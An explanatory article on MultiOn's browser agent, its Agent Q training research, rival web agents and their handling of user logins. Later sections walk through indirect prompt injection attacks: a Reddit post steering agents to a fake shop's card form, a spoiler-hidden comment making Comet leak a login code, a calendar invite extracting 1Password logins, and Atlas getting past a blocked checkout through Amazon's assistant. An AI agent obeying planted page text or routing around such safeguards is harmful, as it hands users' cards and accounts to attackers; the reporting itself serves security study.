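# MultiOn and the early autonomous web agents: what they were and what they meant for safety

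## What was MultiOn, and how did its agent work?

MultiOn was an American startup whose AI agent operated its user's own web browser. A user typed a request in plain English, such as to book a flight or send a calendar invitation, and the agent went through the necessary websites, filling in forms and pressing buttons. Two Stanford students, Div Garg and Omar Shaya, released it to a limited group in 2023, when most people knew language models only as chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, which could only produce bad text, the agent could send the wrong email or buy the wrong ticket, so this very small company encountered safety problems that much larger companies have faced since.

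MultiOn's agent was a web agent, an AI system that carries out a task on websites by reading pages and then clicking, typing and navigating. It read a page mainly through the document object model, or DOM, the browser's structured representation of the page's text, buttons and fields. For a search box with a button beside it, the DOM holds one entry for the box and another for the button, each with its label and its place in the layout.

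### The company and its beta

Garg was a doctoral student in AI who had worked on self-driving cars and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Shaya had led AI product teams at Microsoft and Meta before entering Stanford's business school. By MultiOn's account, they met in a Stanford AI class in 2022, and Garg dropped out of his PhD to start the company.

Accounts differ on when MultiOn began. *Amazon Alexa Fund portfolio company MultiOn aims to be a personal assistant* (Krishnan, 2024) dates the concept to March 2022, Shaya's first work on it to July 2022, and a limited launch of the browser extension to January 2023. Garg told the newsletter Cerebral Valley in early 2024 that work on the agent started in January 2023, before OpenAI sold programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT, so he was "basically hacking ChatGPT to make it work". In a July 2023 podcast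 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Copilot Revolution with Div Garg of MULTI·ON*, he had said his own work started in February. The 2022 dates probably describe Shaya's idea and the 2023 dates Garg's prototype. The difference between January and February seems to come from imprecise memory.

Garg has also called MultiOn "literally the first agent", which is an overstatement. In 2021, OpenAI had already published WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions, and Garg's team later cited WebGPT.

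The product was a Chrome extension that users could install in one click and that worked inside sites where they were already logged in. Garg said in July 2023 that the company could have released it to everyone through Chrome's web store but chose a closed beta so the team could first look for ways to break it. Krishnan reported more than 30,000 people on the waiting list by November 2023, and a few months later Cerebral Valley reported more than 10,000 people in the beta, at a company with six full-time staff. The venture firm General Catalyst led the investors, who included Amazon's Alexa Fund, Samsung Next and Maven Ventures. YesPress's profile of Shaya, *The Man Who Made the AI Say "Please"*, gives the seed round as $20 million at a valuation of $100 million, figures that the company's announcement left out.

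### Ordering a burger

One of Garg's examples in the July 2023 interview was ordering a burger nearby. The agent he described would have done this in a loop, one small step at a time.

The agent starts with whatever page is open, such as the front page of a delivery service. The extension compresses the DOM into a short text that lists what is on the page, with an ID for each element. Compression matters because a raw DOM can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, according to *Agent Q*, a paper from MultiOn and Stanford (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024). Hand-written code did the compression at first. By mid-2023 the company was moving to a trained model that combined the DOM with a screenshot. It kept the output as text so that its engineers could see what the agent was working from.

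The text and the user's request go to a planner model (GPT-4 at the time). The planner writes out its reasoning and picks the next step, such as typing "burger" into the search box. This method of alternating between reasoning and action comes from ReAct, an academic method for prompting language models. MultiOn added an instruction never to give up and always to get as close as possible to the original goal. Garg's reason was that AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two agent programs popular that spring, tended to stray from their task after a mistake and had no way to return to it.

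The planner writes each step in MultiOn's action grammar, a restricted command language, rather than in code for the browser to run. Separate software checks the command before translating it into a click or a keystroke. Putta and colleagues published the seven commands used by their research version of the agent: click, go to an address, type, submit, clear, scroll, and ask the user for help. These limit the agent more than free-form scripts would, since a script can do anything that code on a web page can do. Garg said the grammar helped the agent cope with unfamiliar sites. He also made the stronger claim that the check was a defence against malicious pages.

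The browser carries out the command, a list of burger restaurants appears, and the loop begins again with the new page. In the research version, the model kept a record of its own past actions but dropped every earlier page to save space. Because the agent reads the page again on each pass, a user can help by clicking something on it. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked the agent to add a colleague to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. It found the right person but didn't select his name, which was required before the invitation button would work. Labenz clicked the name himself, and the agent continued.

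The agent normally stopped at checkout to get the user's approval before paying. Otherwise the model judged when a task was complete, and the company was experimenting with a separate critic model to check that judgment. One of Labenz's tests showed why a check was needed. He asked for links to his three most-liked LinkedIn posts, and the agent reached his feed but never returned any links. He could not tell whether it had counted this as a success.

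### Skills, memory and corrections

MultiOn had several ways of adapting the loop to a person or a site. One was the skill, a note in ordinary English, about the length of an index card, on how to do something, such as how to behave as a recruiter on LinkedIn. The agent worked out the actions afresh each time instead of replaying recorded clicks, so a redesigned website would not necessarily break a skill. A user with no technical background could repair one by editing a sentence. Garg wanted a public directory from which the agent would choose the best skill for each site. Labenz warned that somebody could slip a line into a shared skill telling the agent to send money through the payment app Venmo. Garg answered that MultiOn could lock skills, or let people change only their own, but in July 2023 the company had not yet settled on a design.

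User memory was a scratch pad for personal details and standing instructions, such as adding a Zoom link to every calendar invitation. Garg said that users could keep passwords and credit card numbers there and that everything stayed on their own machine. Another layer, still in development, would remember facts from users' requests, so that the agent could later use the address a user gave for the burger to find a barber.

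MultiOn used corrections to improve its agent. The company was building a recorder mode in which a user could demonstrate a task once or twice. MultiOn could give the model these examples while it worked, or use many of them to fine-tune a model (train it further). Garg said the company had already collected 50,000 samples of web interaction and was starting to fine-tune an open model, Falcon 40B, with the aim of replacing GPT-4.

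All this was meant to improve reliability, which Garg named as the main problem. The same request, made ten times, could produce somewhat different behaviour each time, and he thought GPT-4 couldn't reason over 20 or more steps. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg* (January 2024), he argued that language models were unreliable because they had never practised by trial and error, as people do when they learn a confusing website. He proposed training agents on the live internet, either using reversible tasks or stopping just before the agent placed an order.

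### Agent Q

*Agent Q*, the published result of that plan, appeared in August 2024. A booking on OpenTable, the restaurant reservation site, took 13.9 steps on average, and the agent learned only at the end whether it had succeeded. One wrong click in the middle made the whole run fail, and the difficulty was identifying which click it was.

Putta and colleagues dealt with this by having the agent explore alternatives, using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from game-playing programs. On each page the model proposed several possible actions. A critic, which was the same base model with a different prompt, ranked them by how useful they looked. The search then chose an action to try by weighing its estimated value, Q, against how little the search had explored in that direction:

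score = Q + c · √( log N(current page) / (1 + N(next page)) )

Here N counts visits and c sets the appetite for exploration. The agent played the task through to the end, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, and averaged the result into the value of every action on the path. For training, the researchers blended that average with the critic's ranking:

Q = α · Q(search) + (1 − α) · Q(critic)

Whenever two actions on the same page differed in value by more than a set threshold, they became a training pair. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trained the model on these pairs, making it more likely to choose the better action and less likely to choose the worse one. Failures were therefore as useful as successes, since every pair needed a worse action.

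On WebShop, a simulated online store, the full method with search had a success rate of 50.5%, compared with 28.6% for the starting model and 50.0% for the average person. The improvement was much larger on OpenTable, where the starting model was Meta's Llama 3 70B.

| Agent on OpenTable | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, no further training | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o, no further training | 62.6% |
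| Llama fine-tuned on 600 successful runs | 67.2% |
| The same, plus DPO on whole runs | 71.8% |
| Agent Q without the critic's scores | 75.2% |
| Agent Q | 81.7% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, with search during the task | 84.3% |
| Agent Q, with search during the task | 95.4% |

The headline increase from 18.6% to 81.7% after a day of data collection slightly overstates the new technique's effect, because about three quarters of the gain came from the simplest step, fine-tuning on successful runs. The 95.4% figure depends on letting the agent search during the task, trying different courses of action on a live website.

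The OpenTable test covered one site and one kind of task. Another AI model, GPT-4V, graded each run from the final screenshot and a condensed record of the agent's actions. It checked the date and time, the party size and the user's details, and whether the agent had clicked to complete the reservation. No page in the test was designed to deceive the agent. The scoring also did not measure harm. A run that booked the wrong evening scored zero, the same as one that got stuck on the front page, although a safety assessment would mainly need to distinguish between those failures.

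Putta and colleagues warned that the search could make many mistakes that were hard to reverse, especially in email, payments and filings, and that this limited the sites on which anyone could safely use Agent Q. OpenTable was a sensible place to experiment because a restaurant reservation is easy to cancel, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how safe the agent would be on a bank's site.

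### Garg on the larger risks

Garg also thought, though informally, about dangers beyond failed tasks. He said in July 2023 that AI agents need a kill switch, and that they already had one because an agent stops when its owner's budget for calls to OpenAI runs out. But the budget may run out long after someone would want to stop the agent. He also mentioned deliberate controls, such as cutting an agent off from its language model or building a stop into the hardware, but only as possibilities.

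His firmest principle was that an agent should have no access to its own source code. He reasoned that an agent with access could change itself in strange ways, or find a key to a rival model online and keep running after losing its own. The principle is sound, but it would not have covered Agent Q. Researchers changed that agent's behaviour without editing its code, by retraining the model on experience the agent had gathered largely by itself.

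A Stanford professor who saw an early version told Garg that he had invented Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, and Garg partly agreed. In early 2024 he gave the same fear as a reason to keep much of the technology closed, telling Cerebral Valley that bad actors might build "AI viruses, botnets or other dangerous things" on top of MultiOn. Keeping it closed also made commercial sense, and MultiOn was preparing to let outside developers build on its agent through a paid interface. Selling access is compatible with Garg's concern about misuse because a company can cut off a customer but cannot recall published code. However, this holds only if the company monitors what customers do.

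### What became of it

The company changed course four months after *Agent Q*. In MultiOn's *EOY Team and Business Updates* (2024), Shaya, now signing as chief executive, announced that Garg was leaving "to explore new things". He wrote that the market for agents had become crowded and that MultiOn would turn into a purely consumer company under a new name. He gave no closing date for the browser agent, but the company no longer offers it.

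The new name was Please, and YesPress dates the change to January 2025. On Apple's App Store, the seller, Please Platforms, describes an iPhone app for capturing ideas, planning with AI and sharing the plans. The listing still carries a MultiOn email address. Busch's launch notice on the site Product Hunt, *Please*, advertised human professionals who complete tasks on demand. The app sells a "Human Help Request" for $2.99, so people now do some of the errands that MultiOn built its agent to take over.

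Garg continued to work on agents at a new company, AGI, Inc., reusing a name under which he had incorporated MultiOn. Cerebral Valley's 2025 interview *AGI, Inc* describes the company as a spin-out from the MultiOn team, a warmer description than Shaya's. In April 2025 the company released REAL Bench, a set of replica websites where agents' mistakes don't cause real bookings or purchases. AGI, Inc.'s *Meet AGI-0* reports that its current agent succeeded in 99.8% of 1,000 runs on tasks in a copy of Amazon.

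The company has since moved towards phones. In *AGI Inc. Demonstrates Prototype Mobile-Use Agent Platform at MWC*, Garg (2026) described a demonstration with the computer maker Lenovo in which an agent booked a restaurant and ordered a ride through Android apps. He called the demonstration a proof of concept. AGI, Inc. was still publishing in August 2026, when Rich Miner, a co-founder of Android, joined as an adviser.

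## How did MultiOn differ from other early web agents?

Several people had connected a language model to a web browser before Garg. MultiOn was unusual mainly because non-programmers could install it and let it act through their own accounts.

### Was it the first agent?

Garg told Cerebral Valley that MultiOn was the first agent "before 'agent' was even a term". He was wrong about the term, because "agent" was already the standard word in reinforcement learning. In the same answer, he said he had drawn on that literature.

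The oldest close precedent dates from June 2021, when the programmer Sharif Shameem, posting as sharifshameem (2021), gave OpenAI's GPT-3 control of Chrome and the objective "please buy me Airpods". It reached the product page but was then sidetracked by Walmart's privacy policy. Even a simplified DOM was too long for one prompt, so Shameem split it into chunks. He used one prompt per chunk to get a proposed action, then further prompts to compare the proposals in knockout rounds until one remained. The time needed to choose an action therefore grew only with the logarithm of the page's size. If each comparison takes two proposals, a page of eight chunks needs three rounds and a page of sixteen needs four, though the number of model calls and the cost still roughly double.

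Two more precedents followed in September 2022. In *ACT-1* (2022), the startup Adept announced a model it had trained to use software. A Chrome extension gave the model a custom rendering of the visible part of a page, and the model could click, type and scroll. In one demonstration, a single sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, the customer database. Adept reported that ACT-1 could correct a mistake after one piece of human feedback.

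Fifteen days later Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, showed natbot. He credited both Shameem and Adept, and called his own work a toy (natfriedman, 2022). The program opened a browser with Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers from code, and passed a version of the DOM to GPT-3 (Willison, 2022, *nat/natbot*). One person who tried it reported that Walmart blocked it as a bot within about five seconds. In the notes to his code, Friedman suggested adding a recorder to collect human feedback (nat, *natbot*), an idea that MultiOn was pursuing the following year.

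Garg's narrower claim, that he started before AutoGPT, BabyAGI and GPT-4, fits the dates. He can also fairly say that the public saw ACT-1 only in sped-up videos and that natbot was a script for programmers. But other early web agents were also browser extensions. BrowseGPT, built on GPT-3, was presented as a way to find a place to stay or buy a book, though its developers admitted that it sometimes got stuck in a loop. Matt Shumer, chief executive of the writing-software startup HyperWrite, told VentureBeat in 2023 that his company had "the first user-friendly AI agent that can operate a browser like a human".

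### From AutoGPT to Operator

AutoGPT appeared in March 2023 as a free program that people ran on their own computers. Given a goal, it wrote a list of tasks and worked through them by searching the web, reading pages, saving files and running code. It was less specialised than MultiOn and, in one respect, more dangerous. In a Reuters story that Carrier Management ran in July 2023, developers warned that an agent with full access to a computer could accidentally wipe the computer's drive. AutoGPT asked for approval before each command unless the user switched that off. Garg has since said that it "disappeared a few months later", but its developers kept working on it and turned it into a platform for building agents from ready-made blocks.

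HyperWrite's agent came soon after AutoGPT and closely resembled MultiOn. In a demonstration for VentureBeat, it went to the Domino's website and started a pizza order, but the demonstration ended before the payment step. Shumer planned to let a few test users have the agent enter card numbers first.

OpenAI was in less of a hurry. Garg, whom OpenAI had briefed on its plans, told Reuters in 2023 that the company was wary of releasing an open-ended agent before it fully understood the issues.

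The Rabbit r1, a $199 handheld device that shipped in spring 2024, moved the agent off the user's computer. It took spoken requests and sent them to Rabbit's servers, where the agent ran. Fortune (2024) reported that at launch it worked with only Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney. Rabbit added a more general web agent that October.

Also in October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, a feature that let its Claude model operate a whole desktop by looking at screenshots and moving the cursor. It was for developers, who had to supply the computer. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a finished consumer product, at first for American subscribers paying $200 a month. Operator also worked from screenshots, but in a browser on OpenAI's servers.

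| Agent | Where it ran | How it perceived a page | Whose logins it used | Could the user watch and intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-1 | Chrome extension | Custom rendering of the visible page | Those in the browser | Yes, in the demonstrations |
| MultiOn | Chrome extension, with a cloud version planned | Compressed DOM, later with screenshots | The user's existing ones | Yes, in the user's own browser |
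| AutoGPT | User's computer | Text taken from the page | None, unless the user supplied them | Yes, through a text log |
| Rabbit r1 | Rabbit's servers | Through Playwright | The user's, kept as sessions | No live view of the agent at work |
| Computer use | A machine the developer provides | Screenshots | None at the start | Depends on the developer |
| Operator | OpenAI's servers | Screenshots | The user's, after a manual login | Yes, and the user could take over |

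Adept, the maker of ACT-1, had raised $415 million, but in June 2024 its co-founders and most of its team left for Amazon. Amazon also licensed Adept's technology but did not buy the company, although VIPS's teaching page *Adept ACT-1* calls the deal an acquisition. ACT-1 is no longer available. In March 2025, the group around Adept's former chief executive released Nova Act, a browser agent for developers.

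Operator lasted about seven months. OpenAI built Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and closed the separate site at the end of August. Garg was launching a competing company when he called Operator "more of a toy" in his 2025 interview with Cerebral Valley, but reviewers of ChatGPT agent were not much kinder. One at Android Authority asked it to buy everything for a homemade pizza from Walmart, without naming any ingredients, and found it fascinating but "a lot like a toddler struggling to walk at times".

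### What could each agent reach?

A website usually checks a password once, then gives the browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends back with each later request. Until the cookie expires, the site treats whoever presents it as the user. An agent can therefore act on an account without learning the password, and its access depends on which cookies it can use.

MultiOn could use any account the user was logged in to, because it inherited the sessions in their everyday browser. Before a January 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz had MultiOn read his recent tweets, search for AI news and post about what it found. He thought the resulting tweet was below his usual standard, but none of the 5,000 people it reached questioned where it came from, and they had no reason to, because it was posted from his real account.

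Labenz saw the inherited sessions as the product's great convenience. With most other agents, he would have had to create a special-purpose access key before the agent could add a colleague on GitHub. But such a key is also a safeguard, because it carries a list of permissions, and a program with a key for one project cannot touch the others. Because MultiOn worked through the browser, it could do nearly everything on GitHub that Labenz could.

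Some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change, which would stop an agent that has only the user's logged-in session. MultiOn weakened this protection by inviting users to keep passwords in the agent's memory. Garg told The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that MultiOn did block banking sites and some others it considered risky. Email was harder to block because sending it was one of the product's main uses. Most sites let people reset a password through an emailed link, so an attacker who controls an agent with access to the inbox can often get into accounts the user isn't logged in to. An agent that only makes mistakes could do less damage, but it could still send a private document to the wrong person. BrowseGPT's developers told people not to use their extension on pages with private information, which was sound advice but ruled out most of the errands someone would want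 an agent for.

An extension can also send a user's data to outside servers. Garg promised that details in MultiOn's memory stayed on the user's machine, but the planner at that time was GPT-4, which ran on OpenAI's servers. MultiOn therefore had to send OpenAI text from any page the agent worked on, including private pages. More recently, Fortune (2025) reported that the browser extension of Phia, an AI shopping startup, sent user data to the company's servers even when people were not on shopping sites. Maahir Sharma, a former Meta engineer, noticed this after he began testing the extension on Amazon.

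A cloud agent has the opposite problem, because it starts in a browser where nobody is logged in. When Labenz asked in 2023 how MultiOn's planned cloud version would handle this, Garg said the company had "cracked this problem" but would not explain how. Rabbit did publish its method. Users opened a web portal and logged in to services such as DoorDash through a remote view of a browser running on Rabbit's servers. According to Rabbit's *on Playwright*, the company then extracted the session cookie, exchanged it for a stand-in token through a specialist firm, Piiano, and stored the token in its own database.

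The usual alternative is OAuth, a standard that lets a site give an outside service limited access, which the user can later cancel. In *Rabbit r1*, the security researcher Thacker (2024) liked the device but objected that Rabbit had not used OAuth and that people were in effect logging in on somebody else's computer. But OAuth works only where a site supports it and offers the permissions an agent needs.

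Rabbit said in its launch presentation that it never saved usernames and passwords. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Thoughts on Rabbit R1 Device tech?*, argued that this could not be true of an agent working in the cloud, since it would need some way to log in. The agent did need access, but Rabbit could provide it by keeping the logged-in session instead of the password. A session is nearly as useful to a thief until it expires. An r1 that made a mistake could reach only the few services its owner had connected, far fewer than MultiOn could. But a thief who broke into the store of sessions could reach those services for every customer at once.

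Anthropic's computer use started with no stored logins. Anthropic advised developers to run it in a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one) and to keep login details out of it. An attacker who took over such an agent would have no email to read and no saved card to use. The agent could still harm others if the machine had internet access, for instance by filling in forms on strangers' websites. But an agent without accounts is not much help with tasks like ordering a burger, so developers building assistants had a strong reason to add accounts back.

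As a compromise, Operator stopped at login pages and had the user type the password directly into the remote browser. OpenAI said Operator took no screenshots during this step, which kept the password from the model. The agent continued in the logged-in session, so the handover did not limit what it could do in the account. Its real advantage over MultiOn was that it gained access one site at a time. Someone who had used Operator only for groceries had exposed their grocery account but not their inbox. However, the remote browser could stay logged in between tasks, so the number of exposed accounts tended to grow unless the user cleared the saved logins.

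Later designs have mostly refined how the agent gets access to the user's accounts. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a Chrome extension that let Claude work inside the user's browser, as MultiOn had. MultiOn had been working on a connection to the password manager 1Password in 2023, and 1Password now lets Claude log in without seeing the password. The user approves each use of a login, and the approval covers a single session and expires when that session ends or a time limit passes. This is much better than a scratch pad full of passwords, but it doesn't control what Claude does on the site after logging in.

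### The exposed Rabbit keys

Customers of a cloud agent can also be at risk when the agent makes no mistake and never visits a hostile page, as Rabbit's case showed. On May 16, 2024, Rabbitude, a group of hobbyists who take the r1's software apart, obtained Rabbit's source code. In it they found several API keys, the passwords one company's software uses to call another company's service. 404 Media's *Researchers Prove Rabbit AI Breach By Sending Email to Us as Admin* listed keys for the speech service ElevenLabs, Microsoft's Azure, Yelp, Google Maps and the email provider SendGrid. Rabbitude said the keys would have let anyone read every answer any r1 had ever given, change the answers or disable every device.

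The group went public on June 25, and said Rabbit had known for a month without replacing the ElevenLabs key. Rabbit replied that it had learned of an "alleged data breach" that day and was not aware of any leak of customer data. In response, the researchers used the SendGrid key, which still worked, to email journalists from Rabbit's internal addresses. Rabbit then replaced its keys. Android Authority's *Thought the Rabbit R1 saga couldn't get worse?* (2024) reported that Rabbit found other secrets it had not stored properly while doing so.

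A month later, Rabbit gave a fuller reply in *penetration test results and security measures to protect data security*. It blamed an employee, since dismissed, for leaking the keys to "hacktivists", and maintained that a breach of its security systems had not caused the incident. 404 Media's *Rabbit Says Breach 'Not Caused by a Breach'* rejected this, pointing out that a leak by an insider is a common kind of breach. Emily, one of the researchers, said the keys should never have been in the code. She was right, because an employee can't leak keys from code that doesn't contain them, and Rabbit's discovery of more badly stored secrets supports her.

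The harm seems to have been small. Rabbit said it found no abuse in its logs beyond insulting emails, and Rabbitude said it had taken no user data. None of the keys Rabbitude named was for customers' DoorDash or Uber accounts. Rabbit hired a security firm, Obscurity Labs, to test its systems, and the firm found no route from the agent's remote browsers to the stored sessions. It did not test the vault holding those sessions, because the vault belonged to another company and Rabbit could not authorise an attack on it, so the test did not establish how safe the most valuable data was.

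### Dots and Muse

By late 2026 the largest AI companies were offering personal agents to the public. OpenAI launched Dots in September for its more expensive plans and opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) describes agents that browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is about a thousand times the size of MultiOn's beta in early 2024, although some of those people may not use Muse regularly.

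MultiOn started with access to everything the user's browser could open. Dots users choose which accounts to connect, so their agent can start with less. But an agent that handles both email and shopping still needs access to the inbox and a means of payment, the two things a thief would most want. Dots can also start tasks unprompted, when the user may not be watching. MultiOn's users could usually see a mistake happening in their own browser and click to correct it.

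## How could a malicious web page take control of an agent?

An attacker may be able to take control of an agent by placing instructions in content it will read, such as a web page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the attack works, the agent follows the instructions as if they came from its user, and can harm the user even if it otherwise makes no mistakes. The attacker does not need to steal a password or break into a computer.

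The attack works because a language model reads all its input as one sequence of tokens. On each pass through its loop, MultiOn's agent gave the planner model both the user's request and the text of the current page. A developer can label the parts, but the labels are just more text. Training can make a model give the user's orders more weight than a page's, but this is only a learned tendency, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Language models lack the separation found in a browser, which treats a product review purely as something to display and never carries out a request written in it.

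*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al.) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in February 2023, within weeks of Garg's first prototype. Researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would be the user, trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Greshake and colleagues showed that a stranger could do it remotely, and compared reading untrusted text to running untrusted code. One of their targets was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page was open in the Edge browser and could be steered by text on the page that the user could not see.

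The researchers also described how an attacker could put the instructions on a public page pushed up the search rankings, in an email to an AI assistant, or inside an image. A short first instruction can send the model elsewhere to fetch a longer one, which makes the attack harder to spot. The attacker may not need to script every step, since a model given a goal can work out some of them itself. In June 2023, other researchers demonstrated an attack of this kind on AutoGPT.

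### MultiOn's check on actions

When Labenz asked Garg about malicious skills on The Cognitive Revolution in 2023, Garg said he was more worried about prompts hidden on websites, such as an instruction to spread a link to a cryptocurrency wallet. His example in an early 2024 interview with Cerebral Valley was a page containing an instruction to transfer $10,000. He said MultiOn had not seen many such attacks yet. A security expert had tested the product as a white-hat hacker, someone who attacks a system with its owner's permission, and had "found certain issues". Garg did not say what the issues were, but he said MultiOn had been building safeguards against them.

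The defence he described in most detail was the action grammar. He said that software checked each command before the browser carried it out, so MultiOn could make sure the command involved no malicious activity, privacy violation or hacking attempt. He thought the company could "certify everything safe" this way.

Suppose a user has asked for running shoes, and the agent, now at a checkout, writes the command to type the card number into field 7. The checker can confirm that typing is an allowed command, that field 7 exists and that it accepts text. But it cannot tell an honest shop's page from a fraudulent page with the same form, because the command is identical on both and doesn't include who runs the site or whether the user meant to buy anything there.

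The check did prevent a page from getting the agent to run a script or use a command that was not on the list. But the agent could still click, type and submit, which is enough to send an email, share a document or pay a stranger. MultiOn could have added a rule that card numbers go only to approved shops. That would have stopped many frauds, but it would also have stopped the agent from shopping on unfamiliar sites, an ability Garg considered one of the grammar's strengths.

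*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to a more sophisticated defence, in which a second AI model reads only the first one's output and decides whether it is harmful. The second model never sees the malicious page, so the page cannot mislead it, but it also cannot tell whether a card number is going to a shop or to a scammer. Showing it the page would supply that context but also expose it to the attacker's text.

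### The fake refrigerator

Li and colleagues, at Columbia University and the University of Maryland, also attacked MultiOn and Anthropic's computer use directly. They used an imaginary "AI-enhanced" German refrigerator as bait because few real shoppers would search for it. They built a product website with specifications, a privacy notice and a form asking for card details, had Google index it, and posted about the refrigerator on Reddit.

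The attack began with an ordinary shopping request. The agent searched the web and found one of the Reddit posts, which contained instructions to continue on the product website. That site had further instructions to complete the form. Splitting the attack across two sites kept the most suspicious text off Reddit, where moderators might have removed it. The attack required no knowledge of machine learning or of how the agents worked internally.

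Computer use gave away the card number and address in 10 out of 10 trials once it had reached the Reddit post, but in 0 out of 10 when the researchers sent it straight to the malicious site. Li and colleagues conclude that agents implicitly trust established platforms. That is plausible, but an agent sent straight to the site also never saw the post's instruction to complete the user's request there, which may explain part of the difference. The agent did not need much persuading, since the most effective posts were also the plainest, with no pictures and hardly any justification.

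Computer use did no better in two other tests. It downloaded and ran a file from a deliberately suspicious website in all 10 trials of one, and emailed the user's parent to ask for money or card details in all 10 trials of the other. Ten trials is a small sample, since an agent that falls for an attack 80% of the time would still fail all ten in about one experiment in ten. The rates also don't measure how often an agent would come across such a post, which depends on how many an attacker plants.

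These rates are for computer use alone, although some summaries of the paper attribute them to MultiOn. Li and colleagues made several successful attacks on MultiOn early in the project and called it "extremely vulnerable", but the product went offline before they began recording success rates. They report that MultiOn revealed card details from its memory and reliably downloaded and opened an untrustworthy PDF. According to their fuller account, they ran the phishing email test on computer use because MultiOn was already disabled, although their introduction lists MultiOn among the agents that sent phishing emails. They considered MultiOn an ideal target for that test because its extension could use the Gmail account the user was already logged in to, and they were probably right, though nobody measured it.

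Li and colleagues found that card details could remain in MultiOn's long-term memory long after the purchase they were for, and that users could not see what the memory held. Garg had said in a 2023 interview that cards stored with the agent stayed on the user's machine, "private and secure", though MultiOn may have changed its storage between the interview and the tests. Even if the details were stored only on the user's machine, that would protect them from a thief who broke into MultiOn's servers, but not from an agent that took the card number out of memory and typed it into a stranger's form.

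### Comet and the other AI browsers

MultiOn's successors had the same problem. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* described an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which was building a competing agent, but they described the attack in enough detail for Perplexity to check it.

The victim opened a Reddit thread and asked Comet to summarise it. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet followed them. It looked up the victim's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the victim's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the account.

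The same-origin policy, a long-standing browser rule, stops one website from reading another's data. For example, a recipe page cannot read the user's open inbox. The rule did not help here because Comet visited each site as the user, who may read all of them. The user had asked only for a summary, which needed no access to email, but Comet had that access.

Perplexity was slow to fix the vulnerability. Brave reported it on July 25, and Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. The problem appeared to be solved by August 13, but after publishing, Chaikin and Sahib found that it was not and reported it again.

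The security company Zenity then attacked a more valuable target, the password manager 1Password. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions far down in its description, and the user asks Comet to deal with the meeting. Comet opens the user's 1Password account, reveals a stored login and sends it to the attacker. This worked because 1Password's extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the user in to 1Password's website. In a second version, Comet also changed the account's password and collected the recovery details. A second login factor would have stopped the attacker from taking over the account, but not from reading its contents.

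Zenity reported the attack to Perplexity and 1Password in November 2025. Perplexity improved its detection of injections and made Comet stricter about asking before sensitive actions. 1Password added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in and another that makes the extension ask before filling in a password. Zenity said the two together would have stopped the attack, but 1Password didn't change its defaults, so users who never open the settings remain exposed.

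At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity showed attacks on five products: Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge and OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, a single prepared email could hijack Claude when the user asked it to summarize their inbox. Claude then gave away the contents of the Gmail account and shared the user's whole Google Drive with the attacker, even in the mode where it asks before acting. Atlas filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the checkout, but Atlas got around them by typing a request to Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

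Some of the companies issued patches, while others said their products were working as intended. OpenAI had already planned to shut down Atlas that month. Researchers naturally present the attacks that worked, so these demonstrations show that a hijack is possible but not how likely one is.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Developers estimate that likelihood with the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack makes the agent do what the attacker wants. They publish this rate in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) named prompt injection as one of three main risk areas, and a later OpenAI card compared the original Operator with a version built on the o3 model. The figures for 2026 are in reports by VentureBeat, The Decoder, TechRepublic (*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*) and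 Cross (*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026).

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Operator (January 2025) | OpenAI's test of the model alone | 23% |
| Operator on o3 (2025) | Same test | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Agent using a graphical interface, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
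| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Gray Swan's injection test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.87% |

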